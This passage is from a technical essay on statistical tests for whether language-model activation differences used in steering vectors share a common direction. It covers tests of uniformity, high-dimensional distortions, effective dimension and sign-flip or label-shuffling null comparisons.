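Cutting and colleagues prove that, when *n* and *d* are both large, the Rayleigh test has the greatest power against weakly concentrated von Mises–Fisher alternatives of any test whose result stays the same when the whole sample is rotated. The smallest ρ it can detect is of order 1/(√n d^(1/4)). In their simulations, with *n* and *d* set to 30, 100 or 400, rejection rates closely matched the predicted power.

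A different test does better if the researcher can name a direction θ in advance. It rejects uniformity when √(nd) ū·θ exceeds 1.645. With *n* = 250 and *d* = 4,096, a ρ of 0.0016 along θ is enough. For steering, θ could be a vector made from a different set of questions. The test would then probably be more useful than the Rayleigh test, since it checks whether the new differences agree with that vector. θ has to come from other data. Cutting and colleagues point out that using the sample's own mean direction gives the Rayleigh test again.

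Failing to reject uniformity is in some ways more informative than rejecting it. If 250 independent differences in 4,096 dimensions do not pass the Rayleigh cutoff, ρ is probably below 0.02, which means the differences have almost no common direction and their average is mostly noise.

### Opposite directions and the Bingham test

Suppose the pairs fail to capture the behavior, and every activation difference reflects only the answer letter. If 125 differences point along some direction *v* and 125 along −*v*, they cancel exactly and R̄ is zero. The Rayleigh test then does not reject uniformity, although the directions are far from uniform. Reverbel (2026), in *Addressing parity blindness of data-driven Sobolev tests on the hypersphere*, notes that the test cannot detect any distribution with this kind of symmetry, because equal changes on opposite sides of the sphere do not move the average.

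The Bingham test, from 1974, uses squares and products of the coordinates instead of their averages. It starts from the scatter matrix

S = (1/n) Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ

Replacing uᵢ with −uᵢ does not change uᵢuᵢᵀ, so opposite directions no longer cancel. Under uniformity, the expected value of S is the identity matrix divided by *d*, and the statistic measures how far S is from that:

B = (nd(d+2)/2) (tr(S²) − 1/d)

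The trace tr(S²) equals the average *squared* cosine over all n² pairs, including each vector with itself. For fixed *d* and large *n*, B follows a chi-squared distribution with (d−1)(d+2)/2 degrees of freedom. With *d* = 4,096 that is about 8.4 million degrees of freedom, to be tested with 250 observations, but Paindaveine and Verdebout prove that the standardized version also becomes normal however *n* and *d* grow. For large *d*, that version is approximately

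(d/n) Σ [(uᵢ·uⱼ)² − 1/d], summed over pairs i < j

In the answer-letter example, every squared cosine is 1, and the standardized statistic is about 510,000. The cutoff is again 1.645.

The test is correct to reject uniformity, but it does so because of the answer letter. The Rayleigh test can reject for the same reason if the letters are slightly out of balance. With 134 differences along *v* and 116 along −*v*, R̄ is 0.072 and Z is 13.4. Both tests would then reject uniformity in a dataset that contains no information about the behavior.

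The Bingham test also doesn't distinguish directions that gather around an axis from directions that avoid one. *On the power of axial tests of uniformity on spheres* (2019) explains that the test rejects uniformity when the eigenvalues of S vary too much. This happens when one eigenvalue is unusually large because the directions gather around an axis, or unusually small because they avoid it. The test can also reject uniformity when differences merely vary more along some directions than others, as activations usually do.

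The Bingham test cannot distinguish a distribution from the uniform one if both have the same scatter matrix. Ehler and Galanis (2011), in *Frame theory in directional statistics*, found a physical example in experiments with small rods packed into a flat container. When the rods lined up along one axis, the test rejected uniformity at the 1% level. In another image, the container walls had pushed the rods into three groups, with axes about 60 degrees apart. The groups were easy to see, but the test did not reject uniformity even at the 5% level.

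This is less of a worry for steering, because directions can balance the scatter matrix perfectly only if they span the whole space, which takes at least *d* of them. Three axes can do this in a plane, but in 4,096 dimensions even 3,000 are too few.

### The smallest angle between two points

*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) bases a test on the smallest angle between any two vectors. If the directions cluster, this angle should be smaller than chance would allow, and the test then rejects uniformity.

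In high dimensions, even the closest pair in a uniform sample is nearly at right angles. If *d* grows much faster than (log n)², the largest cosine satisfies

d cos²(θ_min) ≈ 4 log n − log log n

plus a random term whose distribution Cai and colleagues derive. With *n* = 250 and *d* = 4,096, there are 31,125 pairs, and the closest is typically about 86.4 degrees apart. The test rejects uniformity at the 5% level if any pair is closer than about 85.8 degrees, which is a cosine of 0.073.

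The statistic depends on a single pair of vectors, so the test is good at finding a few vectors that nearly coincide but often misses weak agreement shared by all of them. In simulations by Cai and colleagues in two to five dimensions, its false-rejection rate stayed slightly below 5%. Its power rose from 20% in two dimensions to 91% in five for vectors with only positive coordinates, but only from 6% to 18% for vectors whose coordinates had a correlation of 0.5 with each other.

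In a steering dataset, two questions with almost the same wording would probably be enough to make the test reject uniformity. The rejection would be evidence that the examples are not independent, but it would not show whether the other 248 differences have anything in common.

### Sobolev tests

The Rayleigh and Bingham tests belong to a larger family, the Sobolev tests. Each member computes

(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ vₖ² hₖ(uᵢ·uⱼ)

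where hₖ is a particular polynomial of degree *k* and the weights vₖ are the researcher's choice. Putting all the weight on *k* = 1 gives the Rayleigh test, and putting it all on *k* = 2 gives the Bingham test. Higher degrees respond to finer patterns.

A Sobolev test with only finitely many nonzero weights always misses some departures from uniformity. García-Portugués, Paindaveine and Verdebout (2025), in *On a class of Sobolev tests for symmetry, their detection thresholds, and asymptotic powers*, show that a test using only odd degrees misses alternatives that affect only the even ones, and vice versa. An odd-only test misses the split between *v* and −*v* for this reason.

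One remedy is to use the data to choose how many degrees to include, with a penalty for each extra one. The statistician Peter Jupp proposed such a test in 2008 and proved that, with enough data, it detects any fixed departure from uniformity. But Reverbel found that when the departure is weak, the procedure almost always stops at *k* = 1, so it becomes the Rayleigh test and misses the same departures. Reverbel therefore adapted the test to always include *k* = 2. In simulations in three dimensions, the adapted test detected weak concentration around an axis that Jupp's version missed, but it had somewhat less power against von Mises–Fisher data.

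For dimensions in the thousands, *High-dimensional Sobolev tests on hyperspheres* (Ebner, García-Portugués and Verdebout, 2025) derives the distribution of these statistics under uniformity when *n* and *d* grow at any rates. It also analyzes weak von Mises–Fisher alternatives, where a test built on a single polynomial of degree above 1 needs a larger ρ than the Rayleigh test does. Testing for finer patterns therefore does not help detect a shared mean direction, which is the question that matters most for steering.

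### Comparing all the pairwise cosines

The Rayleigh test uses the average of the pairwise cosines, the Bingham test uses the average of their squares, and the smallest-angle test uses their maximum. *Detecting non-uniform patterns on high-dimensional hyperspheres* (Jiang and Pham, 2025) uses their whole distribution, and proves that any departure from uniformity changes the distribution of the cosine between two independent draws.

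Their statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

T = max over t of | (share of pairs with uᵢ·uⱼ ≤ t) − m(t) |

where m(t) is the probability that two uniform vectors have a cosine of at most *t*. When *n* and *d* are both large, √(n(n−1)/2) T follows the same distribution as the classical Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares a sample with a known curve. The 5% cutoff is 1.36. With 250 differences, the test rejects uniformity if the curves differ anywhere by more than 1.36/√31,125, or 0.77 percentage points.

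Jiang and Pham prove that the test's probability of rejecting uniformity approaches 1 if *n* times the true gap between the curves grows without limit. In a fixed dimension, the test therefore eventually detects every departure from uniformity. No test can reliably detect every alternative whose gap is a small multiple of 1/*n*.

They also studied three alternatives: the von Mises–Fisher distribution, the Watson distribution (which concentrates equally around both ends of an axis) and a uniform distribution on a subspace with slightly fewer dimensions. In the regimes they analyzed, their test can detect departures from uniformity of the smallest order that any test could detect. The Rayleigh, Bingham and smallest-angle tests each miss this for at least one of the three alternatives.

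The simulations used 80 observations in 80 dimensions for the von Mises–Fisher and subspace alternatives, and 400 observations in 600 dimensions for the Watson distribution. The new test was the only one with strong power in all three settings, though the Rayleigh test had slightly more power against the von Mises–Fisher alternative and the Bingham test had slightly more against the subspace alternative.

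Jiang and Pham also constructed a distribution that all three older tests fail to detect. It consists of tiny clusters centered at *d* + 1 points, with a cosine of exactly −1/d between any two points. The average and the scatter matrix match those of uniform data, and a small sample is unlikely to contain two vectors from the same cluster. The new test detects the distribution because the pairwise cosines are nearly all equal instead of following a bell curve. The proof requires *d* to be much larger than n², so a sample of 250 would need far more than 62,500 dimensions. With *d* = 4,096, about eight pairs in such a sample would share a cluster, and the smallest-angle test would detect them.

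The table compares the four tests on von Mises–Fisher data with *n* = 250 and *d* = 4,096. For each test, it gives the approximate ρ at which the statistic's typical value reaches its 5% cutoff. These ρ values are calculated from the limiting distributions, not from simulations.

| Test | ρ needed | Detects an even split between v and −v? |
|---|---|---|
| Rayleigh | 0.012 | No |
| Jiang and Pham | 0.017 | Yes |
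| Bingham | 0.042 | Yes |
| Smallest angle | 0.1 | Only if the two bundles are tight |

The generality of Jiang and Pham's test is also a drawback for someone who wants to know whether a steering vector makes sense, because the more kinds of departure from uniformity a test can detect, the less a rejection shows about which one is present. The Bingham test already has this problem. By Jiang and Pham's formula, it would reach its cutoff for rejecting uniformity if the 250 differences had no common direction and were spread evenly over about 4,040 of the 4,096 dimensions.

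### What a rejection leaves open

Rejecting uniformity supports the claim that the differences have a common direction, but only if the rejection comes from a Rayleigh test or a test against a direction specified in advance. The other tests can reject uniformity even when ρ is zero. A rejection doesn't support the other two claims that "a single direction" can stand for, because one is stronger than a common direction and the other, control, needs an experiment on the model.

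The Rayleigh test also requires independent examples. Each exact duplicate in a dataset of 250 adds a cosine of 1 to the sum over pairs, which raises Z by √(2d)/n, or 0.36. Five duplicates raise it by 1.8, which is more than the cutoff. Reworded questions have a similar effect. Even if the examples are independent and the common direction is real, that direction may come from something other than the behavior, such as the letter or length of the answer.

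Rejecting uniformity is not evidence for the second claim, that the differences form one cluster. The two tight bundles and the loose cloud both have ρ = 0.5, and with *n* = 250 and *d* = 4,096, both have an expected Z of about 2,800. A huge Z, or a tiny p-value, is strong evidence that ρ is not zero, but it doesn't show how the differences are arranged around their average.

The Rayleigh test can reject uniformity even when there are many more than two directions. Suppose that each activation difference points exactly along one of *k* equally likely directions, all at right angles to each other. The average then has length ρ = 1/√k. With ten directions, ρ is 0.32 and the expected Z is about 1,130. Even with *k* = 4,096, one direction for each dimension of the space, ρ is 1/64, or 0.016. That is above the 0.012 needed, and the test would reject uniformity in nearly nine samples out of ten.

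## How do thousands of dimensions distort these numbers?

Most people's intuition about angles and clusters comes from two or three dimensions and is badly wrong in 4,096. In that many dimensions, data with no preferred direction can give an estimated κ of 260. The Rayleigh test can reject uniformity in 40% of datasets that have no common direction, instead of the intended 5%. Short calculations reveal most of these distortions, and some are easy to correct.

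### Random directions are nearly at right angles

The cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. In three dimensions this is 0.58, and every cosine from −1 to 1 is equally likely. In 4,096 dimensions it is only 0.016, so 95% of random pairs are between 88.2 and 91.8 degrees apart.

A cosine of 0.1 is therefore unremarkable in three dimensions but 6.4 standard deviations from zero in 4,096. The relationship is still weak, since only 1% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) compares steering vectors made from text with those made from images, and divides each cosine by its standard deviation in a baseline. The result helps rule out chance, but readers still need the cosine itself to judge how strong the agreement is.

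A right angle between two steering vectors isn't evidence that the model keeps the two behaviors apart. In 4,096 dimensions, one could draw more than 100,000 random directions before expecting one pair with a cosine beyond ±0.1. Oskin (2026) warns in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* that angles near 90 degrees are easy to over-read in high dimensions, and so compares measurements with matched random controls. The linear representation hypothesis doesn't require right angles either. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that two different features can have representation vectors pointing in almost the same direction. They must be nearly orthogonal only under a further restriction, such as keeping the lengths of the vectors that represent and read them close to 1.

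### R̄ has a floor

Because R̄² contains a 1/n term, pure noise gives an R̄ near 1/√n, or about 0.063 for 250 differences and 0.32 for ten.

The scatter around the floor shrinks as the dimension grows, although the floor itself stays the same. For 250 uniform vectors in three dimensions, R̄ falls between 0.02 and 0.11 in 95% of samples. In 4,096 dimensions, that range is 0.062 to 0.065. A researcher who repeated the high-dimensional measurement on new noise would get almost the same R̄ every time, and could easily mistake that stability for a real effect.

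Comparing R̄ between datasets of different sizes is especially risky. Suppose one behavior has ten pairs and no common direction, while another has 250 pairs and a true ρ of 0.2. The first will have an R̄ of about 0.32 and the second about 0.21, so the behavior with no common direction looks more concentrated. The unbiased estimate of ρ² avoids this problem.

Directional agreement is also above zero even for pure noise. With 250 noise differences of equal length, the average cosine with the steering vector is 0.063, four times the typical size of a cosine between two random directions.

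### κ depends on the width of the model

κ is roughly dR̄/(1 − R̄²), so the same R̄ gives a larger κ in a wider model. The table applies this formula to noise for models with 768 and 4,096 coordinates.

| Differences (*n*) | R̄ on pure noise | κ̂ at *d* = 768 | κ̂ at *d* = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316 | 270 | 1,439 |
| 50 | 0.141 | 111 | 591 |
| 250 | 0.063 | 49 | 260 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 24 | 130 |

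The κ estimate of 260 comes from data with no preferred direction, even though a true κ of 260 would make the density at the mean direction e⁵²⁰ times the density at the opposite point.

An R̄ of 0.5 corresponds to a κ of about 1.8 in three dimensions, 2,730 in 4,096 dimensions, and 3,413 in the 5,120 dimensions of the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Someone comparing the two Llama models by κ would conclude that the behavior was 25% more concentrated in the larger one, although the differences agree equally well in both.

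A given κ also means a much wider spread in high dimensions than in low ones. In three dimensions, a κ of 2,730 would put 95% of the vectors within 2.7 degrees of the mean direction. In 4,096 dimensions, it puts nearly all of them between 58 and 62 degrees away. The density is still highest at the mean direction, but so little of the sphere's area is near it that almost no vectors land there.

Cutting and colleagues point out that κ has to grow like √d before a von Mises–Fisher vector behaves noticeably differently from a uniform one. When *d* = 4,096, √d is 64, and a κ of that size raises the average cosine with the mean direction from 0 to 0.016, or one standard deviation. Dividing κ by *d* would make it roughly comparable across models of different widths, but the estimate of ρ² needs no such adjustment.

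### Effective dimension

So far the noise has been uniform. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and this makes chance cosines larger.

Let Σ = E[uuᵀ] be the second-moment matrix of the unit differences, the population version of the scatter matrix in the Bingham test. Its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d add up to 1, and each is the share of squared length that falls along one axis. For two independent draws u and u′, the average squared cosine is

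E[(u·u′)²] = tr(Σ²) = λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²

The effective dimension is the reciprocal of this:

d_eff = 1 / tr(Σ²)

The effective dimension, d_eff, equals *d* if the differences vary equally in every direction, and 50 if they vary equally along 50 axes and not at all along the rest. If the differences share no common direction, the cosine between two of them has a standard deviation of 1/√d_eff. An effective dimension of 50 makes that 0.14 instead of 0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 between two unrelated differences would be ordinary.

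This upsets the Rayleigh test, whose standardized statistic Z adds up the cosines over all pairs and assumes that each has variance 1/d. If the variance is really 1/d_eff, then

Var(Z) = ((n−1)/n) (d/d_eff)

With *n* = 250, *d* = 4,096 and d_eff = 50, the standard deviation of Z is 9.0 instead of 1, so the cutoff of 1.645 is only 0.18 standard deviations above zero. If Z were normal, the test would reject 43% of the time. Z is somewhat skewed, which lowers the rejection rate to about 40%.

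The differences are not uniform, so rejecting uniformity is correct here, but the rejection is not evidence of a common direction. Keeping the error rate at 5% would require raising the cutoff for R̄ from 0.064 to about 0.073. This matters for weak agreement but not for strong agreement, because an R̄ of 0.5 is far above either cutoff. One fix is to compute Z with an estimate of d_eff in place of *d*. Another is to compare the observed R̄ with its values after randomly flipping the signs of the differences, which doesn't require estimating the dimension.

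Uneven variation also makes κ ambiguous. If the differences occupy only 50 dimensions, an R̄ of 0.5 gives a κ of 33 when the researcher enters 50 in the formula, but 2,730 when they enter the full width.

### Estimating the effective dimension

The obvious estimate, 1/tr(S²), where S is the sample's scatter matrix, is too low because tr(S²) includes each vector's comparison with itself. The estimate cannot exceed the sample size, *n*. For 250 uniform differences in 4,096 dimensions, it is about 236.

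Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, analyze this bias for the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλₖ)² / Σλₖ²

where the λₖ are the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix. This is the same formula as d_eff, without the requirement that the eigenvalues add up to 1. For *P* inputs and *Q* recorded neurons, they find that the plain estimate behaves approximately as

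1/estimate ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true value

The term in *Q* matters in neuroscience, where electrodes record only some neurons. A language model researcher can record every coordinate, so only the term in *P* remains. If the true value is 940, for example, 250 inputs give an estimate of about 200. Chun and colleagues correct the bias by averaging only over terms whose indices all differ. For unit differences with no common direction, the equivalent correction is to average the squared cosines over pairs of different examples and take the reciprocal.

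A common direction alone lowers the effective dimension. If ρ = 0.5, at least a quarter of the squared length lies along the mean direction, so d_eff cannot exceed 16 however evenly the rest is scattered. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which measures how varied language models' outputs are, subtracts the mean before computing such numbers because the mean direction would otherwise dominate them. For steering data, subtracting the mean makes it possible to measure how unevenly the differences scatter separately from how well they agree.

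Papers also use a second measure, effective rank, which is based on the entropy of the eigenvalues and gives more weight to the many small ones than the participation ratio does. Values of the two measures aren't comparable, because they can differ widely on the same data. If half the variance lies along one axis and the other half is spread evenly over 1,000 more, the participation ratio is 4 and the effective rank is 63.

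### How uneven real activations are

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues measured chance cosines in Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). They compared the vectors that adjacent layers add to the activation, taking each layer's vector from a different token so that any agreement would be accidental. The standard deviation of these cosines was 0.033, about twice the 0.016 expected from vectors with uniformly random directions. That corresponds to an effective dimension of about 940. In the layers that mattered most for their study, the top 500 to 800 principal components accounted for 80% of the variance.

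Patrawala and colleagues study layers that partly undo the work of the previous layer, which they define as a cosine below −0.1 between the two layers' contributions. A cosine of −0.1 is six standard deviations below zero for uniformly distributed vectors, but about three using the measured spread. At an effective dimension of 940, the Rayleigh test in the running example would reject uniformity about 21% of the time even if the vectors had no common direction.

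Activations can be much more uneven. Oskin trained small models with 768 coordinates and 12 layers, and found a participation ratio of roughly ten in the middle layers and 70 or more in the last. Researchers usually steer in the middle layers, where the activations were most uneven.

Larger models do not necessarily spread all of this variation over more dimensions. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and separated out the part of the activation most closely tied to the predicted token. On prompts that call for a one-token answer, as multiple-choice steering questions do, this part had fewer than 20 effective dimensions regardless of the model's width, partly because the method caps two of its three components at 12 directions each. The rest of the activation did spread over more dimensions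 in wider models.

These measurements don't cover activation differences, which may be less uneven. Subtracting one activation in a pair from the other cancels the variation they share, which is often the largest part. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (Razdan and Balamurugan, 2026) compared paired differences with activations from one side of the pairs, across three models and seven behaviors, including sycophancy and hallucination. In all 21 comparisons, a filter computed from the covariance matrix had a higher effective rank for the differences. The effective dimension of 50 used above is therefore an illustration, and anyone running the test should estimate the value for their own differences.

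### Which quantities survive a change of coordinates?

How unevenly the data vary depends on the coordinates as well as the model, because stretching an axis makes the data vary more along it. Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by which changes of coordinates leave them unchanged. Each row of the table allows fewer changes of coordinates than the row above, so more measurements stay the same.

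| Permitted change | What it preserves |
|---|---|
| Any invertible stretching or mixing of coordinates, plus a shift | Rank, and which subspaces contain or intersect which |
| Rotation, uniform scaling and a shift | Also angles between directions, effective rank and participation ratio |
| Rotation and a shift | Also lengths, distances and the size of a steering push |

R̄, κ̂ and the tests of uniformity are all built from cosines, so they belong in the second row. Stretching a single axis can create a common direction where there was none. Take three differences of length 2, spaced 120 degrees apart: (2, 0), (−1, 1.73) and (−1, −1.73). Their unit vectors sum to zero, so R̄ is 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by ten gives (20, 0), (−10, 1.73) and (−10, −1.73), and R̄ rises to 0.32. Whether the unit differences cancel therefore depends on the coordinates, even though the plain mean of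 these differences is zero in all of them.

Vector lengths are even less reliable. Yao and colleagues note that one common steering method rescales its vectors to the same length across behaviors, while another keeps the lengths the prompts produced. The same multiplier λ can therefore produce different displacements in the two methods.

Training still produces one particular set of coordinates, and the angles measured in them are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but say that a researcher who wants to claim more has to show that the geometry is stable across training runs. Oskin found that two models trained from different random seeds represented their concepts in coordinate frames about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated frames would be. A rotation between models changes the steering vector but does not change R̄, so concentration could be stable across training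 runs even when the vector is not.

A shift common to all activations changes the raw activations but cancels out of the differences between them. This matters because raw activations often sit far from the origin. In the middle layers of UniAR, a model that handles text and images, *Cross-modal Steering Vectors* found an average cosine of 0.75 between two random text activations and 0.65 between a text activation and an image activation. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) measured a baseline cosine of 0.988 in Gemma-3, using 20 emotionally neutral sentences. Opposite emotions did not have a negative cosine in any of the models in that study. In SmolLM2, the cosine between "happy" and "sad" was 0.32, which doesn't indicate similarity because the model's baseline was about 0.81.

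### Whitening can manufacture right angles

Some researchers whiten the space, rescaling it so that a chosen set of vectors varies equally in every direction. This raises the effective dimension of those vectors to nearly *d* and shrinks the cosines expected by chance to about 1/√*d*. Unrelated vectors therefore move closer to right angles whether or not the model has learned anything.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues make this argument in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a response to a study by Park and colleagues. That study found that related categories, such as kinds of animal, form regular shapes called simplices (triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional versions) in whitened coordinates. Golechha and colleagues also got simplices from random sets of words, and found the same geometry in random, untrained word vectors after whitening. Lee and colleagues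 describe a similar weakness in the earlier claim that concepts that can vary independently have orthogonal vectors, since random concepts are nearly orthogonal too.

The criticism applies to findings that two directions are at right angles. It doesn't undermine Park and colleagues' other result, that matched word pairs align with a shared direction, because they compared those pairs with 100,000 random pairs.

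Whitening a steering dataset by its own second moments is much worse, because it can make nearly parallel differences orthogonal. For example, the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98. Their second-moment matrix is diagonal, with entries 1 and 0.01. Whitening divides each coordinate by the square root of its entry, which gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0.

The same thing happens to any *n* linearly independent vectors when *n* is at most *d*. Write the differences as the rows of a matrix X = UDVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. Whitening within the span of the data replaces the singular values in *D* with a constant, so the whitened matrix is √n UVᵀ. Its table of dot products is

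(√n UVᵀ)(√n UVᵀ)ᵀ = nI

Every pair is exactly orthogonal, so R̄ equals 1/√n. For 250 differences in 4,096 dimensions, R̄ would be 0.063 even if the original differences pointed in almost the same direction. A researcher who wants to whiten should estimate the scaling from a separate and much larger set of activations.

### Prompts from one template are not independent

Steering datasets often reuse a few templates, and differences from one template may share a component that has nothing to do with the behavior.

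Suppose there are *n* differences in groups of *m*, one group per template. Differences from the same template have an average cosine of *r*, and those from different templates have an average cosine of zero. Then the average value of R̄² is

E[R̄²] = (1 + (m−1)r) / n

This is the noise floor for a smaller sample, of size

n_eff = n / (1 + (m−1)r)

With 250 differences from five templates and *r* = 0.2, the effective sample size is 23. The floor of R̄ rises from 0.063 to 0.21, and the average Z is about 440. An *r* of only 0.0008 is enough to raise the average Z to its cutoff. This is probably the most dangerous distortion in this section in practice, because a handful of accidental directions can produce an overwhelming rejection.

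Whether that rejection is wrong depends on the population being tested. The five template directions have a nonzero average, which new questions in the same templates would share but new templates would not.

The correction for R̄, which leaves out comparisons between a vector and itself, can be extended to leave out all comparisons between vectors from the same template. If the templates are a random sample of possible templates, this gives an unbiased estimate of ρ². With five templates of 50 questions each, 25,000 pairs of vectors remain, but they come from only ten pairs of templates, so the estimate is less precise than it would be with 25,000 independent pairs.

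If the same questions appear in every template, pairs that share a question must also be excluded. For each behavior, Razdan and Balamurugan combined each of five instruction pairs with each of 20 questions. They kept all examples of a question together when splitting the data, and resampled whole questions when computing uncertainty. This accounts for repeated questions, but the same instructions still appear on both sides of the split. In a separate experiment, they tested how well linear probes could still predict the behavior after various edits to the activations. There they also held out whole instruction templates, and the ranking of the methods did not change.

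Adding questions to a dataset cannot fix a problem with the answer format they all share, because the dataset still samples only one format. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* compared steering vectors with random vectors of the same length under four answer formats. The standardized effect was 4.94 with the original answer labels and close to 5 in two other formats, but it was zero when the labels were reversed.

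## What should an observed concentration be compared with?

An R̄ of 0.3 means little until we know what R̄ would be if the behavior contributed nothing. Tests of uniformity assume that the differences would then be spread evenly over the sphere. Real activations rarely are, so rejecting uniformity mostly confirms that activations are unevenly spread, which researchers already knew.

A better null hypothesis keeps the known features of the data and removes only the one in question. The table lists the main options.

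| Comparison | What it keeps | What a rejection supports |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sphere | Only *n* and *d* | The directions do not cover the sphere evenly |
| Random signs | The axis of every difference | The two texts in a pair differ in a consistent way |
| Shuffled labels | The activations | The activations carry information about the label |
| Unrelated pairs | The model, layer and prompt format | The differences agree more than those between other texts |
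| Random weights | The architecture and the prompts | Training increased the agreement |

None of these rejections identifies the behavior as the cause, because anything else that consistently separates the two texts could have the same effect.

### The sign-flip test

*Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (2019) traces this test to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1935. Applied to unit differences, it works as follows:

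1. Compute R̄ from the unit differences uᵢ.
2. Toss a fair coin for each difference, and set εᵢ to 1 or −1.
3. Compute R̄ again, using εᵢuᵢ in place of uᵢ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 *B* times, for example 10,000.
5. Compute p = (1 + the number of flipped values at least as large as the original R̄) / (B + 1).

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which uses the same kind of test on other measurements, explains why the 1 is added. The observed signs are one of the arrangements possible under the null hypothesis, so they should be counted. Without them, p could be zero, which can't be justified from a finite number of draws.

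Flipping signs preserves the uneven variance because (εᵢuᵢ)(εᵢuᵢ)ᵀ = uᵢuᵢᵀ, so the scatter matrix stays the same. The cosines between pairs of examples keep their size and change only in sign:

R̄² = 1/n + (2/n²) Σ εᵢεⱼ uᵢ·uⱼ, summed over pairs i < j

The sum averages to zero over all possible signs, so the mean of R̄² is the noise floor, 1/n. The variance of R̄² is (4/n⁴) Σ (uᵢ·uⱼ)². If the differences have a low effective dimension, their squared cosines are large, and the sign-flipped values of R̄² vary correspondingly more.

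A real common direction also makes the squared cosines larger, but the test loses little power as a result. For 250 differences from a von Mises–Fisher distribution with ρ = 0.5 and *d* = 4,096, about 95% of the flipped values would be below 0.083, while the observed R̄ would be about 0.5.

The test assumes that, if the null hypothesis is true, flipping the signs of any of the differences leaves the distribution of the sample unchanged, so each difference was as likely to come out as its exact opposite. *Multiple testing* (2026) gives the general theorem that tests of this kind keep their false-rejection rate at or below the chosen level. The guarantee holds for any sample size and any dimension.

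This symmetry is a stronger condition than ρ = 0. Directions split evenly among three points 120 degrees apart average to zero, but they are not symmetric because none has an opposite. A rejection could therefore come from asymmetry alone. *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions* (2019) proves that a sign-flip test stays accurate in large samples even when the data are very skewed, but this gives only limited reassurance for 250 vectors in 4,096 dimensions.

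If differences from the same template share an accidental component, the researcher should flip their signs together. Five templates have only 32 sign patterns, and reversing every sign leaves R̄ unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. With five templates, the test therefore cannot reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, however strongly the differences agree. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) gives the general limit as 2/2^F for *F* units and uses eight, which allows p-values down to 0.008.

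### Sign flips as a control for steering

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, applied sign flips to the effect of a steering vector instead of to R̄. They made a vector against sycophancy from 128 prompt pairs in Qwen3-14B, 320 vectors from the same pairs with random signs, and 320 uniformly random directions. They scaled all of these to change the model's predictions on neutral prompts by the same amount.

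The real vector raised the behavior score by 4.23. None of the uniformly random directions raised it as much, and their average effect was 1.12. Four of the sign-flipped vectors raised it more than the real vector did, which gave a corrected p-value of 0.016, above the cutoff of 0.01 that Luo and colleagues had set in advance.

The sign-flipped vectors were often close to the real one. A quarter had a cosine above 0.5 with it, and the four that beat it all had cosines above 0.8. Luo and colleagues derive an approximation for the standard deviation of these cosines:

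A = rms(Δᵢ·μ) / rms(‖Δᵢ‖)

Here μ is the steering vector's direction and rms is the root mean square over the pairs. In this dataset, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. Adding more pairs does not reduce the standard deviation.

The overlap doesn't invalidate the p-value, but it limits what the comparison can distinguish. Random signs rarely cancel exactly, so the average of the flipped differences usually keeps some of the common direction. This is harmless in a test on R̄ because that average is short. In a steering test, however, scaling the average up to full strength also enlarges its component along the common direction. The sign-flip test is therefore better suited to testing concentration than steering effects.

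### Shuffled labels

Swapping the two labels within a pair flips the sign of that pair's difference, so shuffling labels within pairs is the same as randomly flipping signs. If the examples aren't paired, the researcher can shuffle the labels across all examples and recompute the difference between group means. This test is usually less sensitive because variation in topic no longer cancels out.

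Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, used shuffling to test a related linear claim, that a sentence's embedding (one vector for the whole sentence) is roughly the sum of vectors for the concepts it mentions. They took 2,458 sentences, each labeled with three or four of 47 concepts, such as location or genre, and averaged the embeddings for each of the 90 combinations of concepts. They then left out one combination at a time, fitted concept vectors to the rest, and added the vectors for the concepts in the omitted combination to predict its average embedding.

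For comparison, they shuffled the pairing of sentences and labels 100 times. The table gives the average cosine between predicted and actual embeddings, and how often the correct combination was among the five closest to the prediction.

| Embeddings | Cosine, real | Cosine, shuffled | Top five, real | Top five, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
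| Llama 2 7B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

Every difference between real and shuffled labels was significant at the 1% level. Llama had the highest cosine but the smallest gain over shuffling, because its embeddings all resemble each other. The pattern is even clearer in an untrained BERT model, an older kind of language model, whose cosine was 0.9884 with real labels and 0.9882 with shuffled ones.

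For the same untrained model, the correct combination was still among the top five 44% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Some of the structure was apparently in the sentences' words before any training. Shuffling the labels can't separate that structure from what the model learned.

The shuffled data should also go through every step of the analysis. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave models a hint that named a wrong answer, and found a direction in the activations that encoded which answer the hint named. In one model, editing activations along this direction affected the model's predictions while it explained its answer more than editing along a random direction with matched geometry did. But a direction fitted the same way to scrambled hint labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect. Comparing only with the random direction would have made the result look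 much more specific than it was.

### Unrelated prompt pairs

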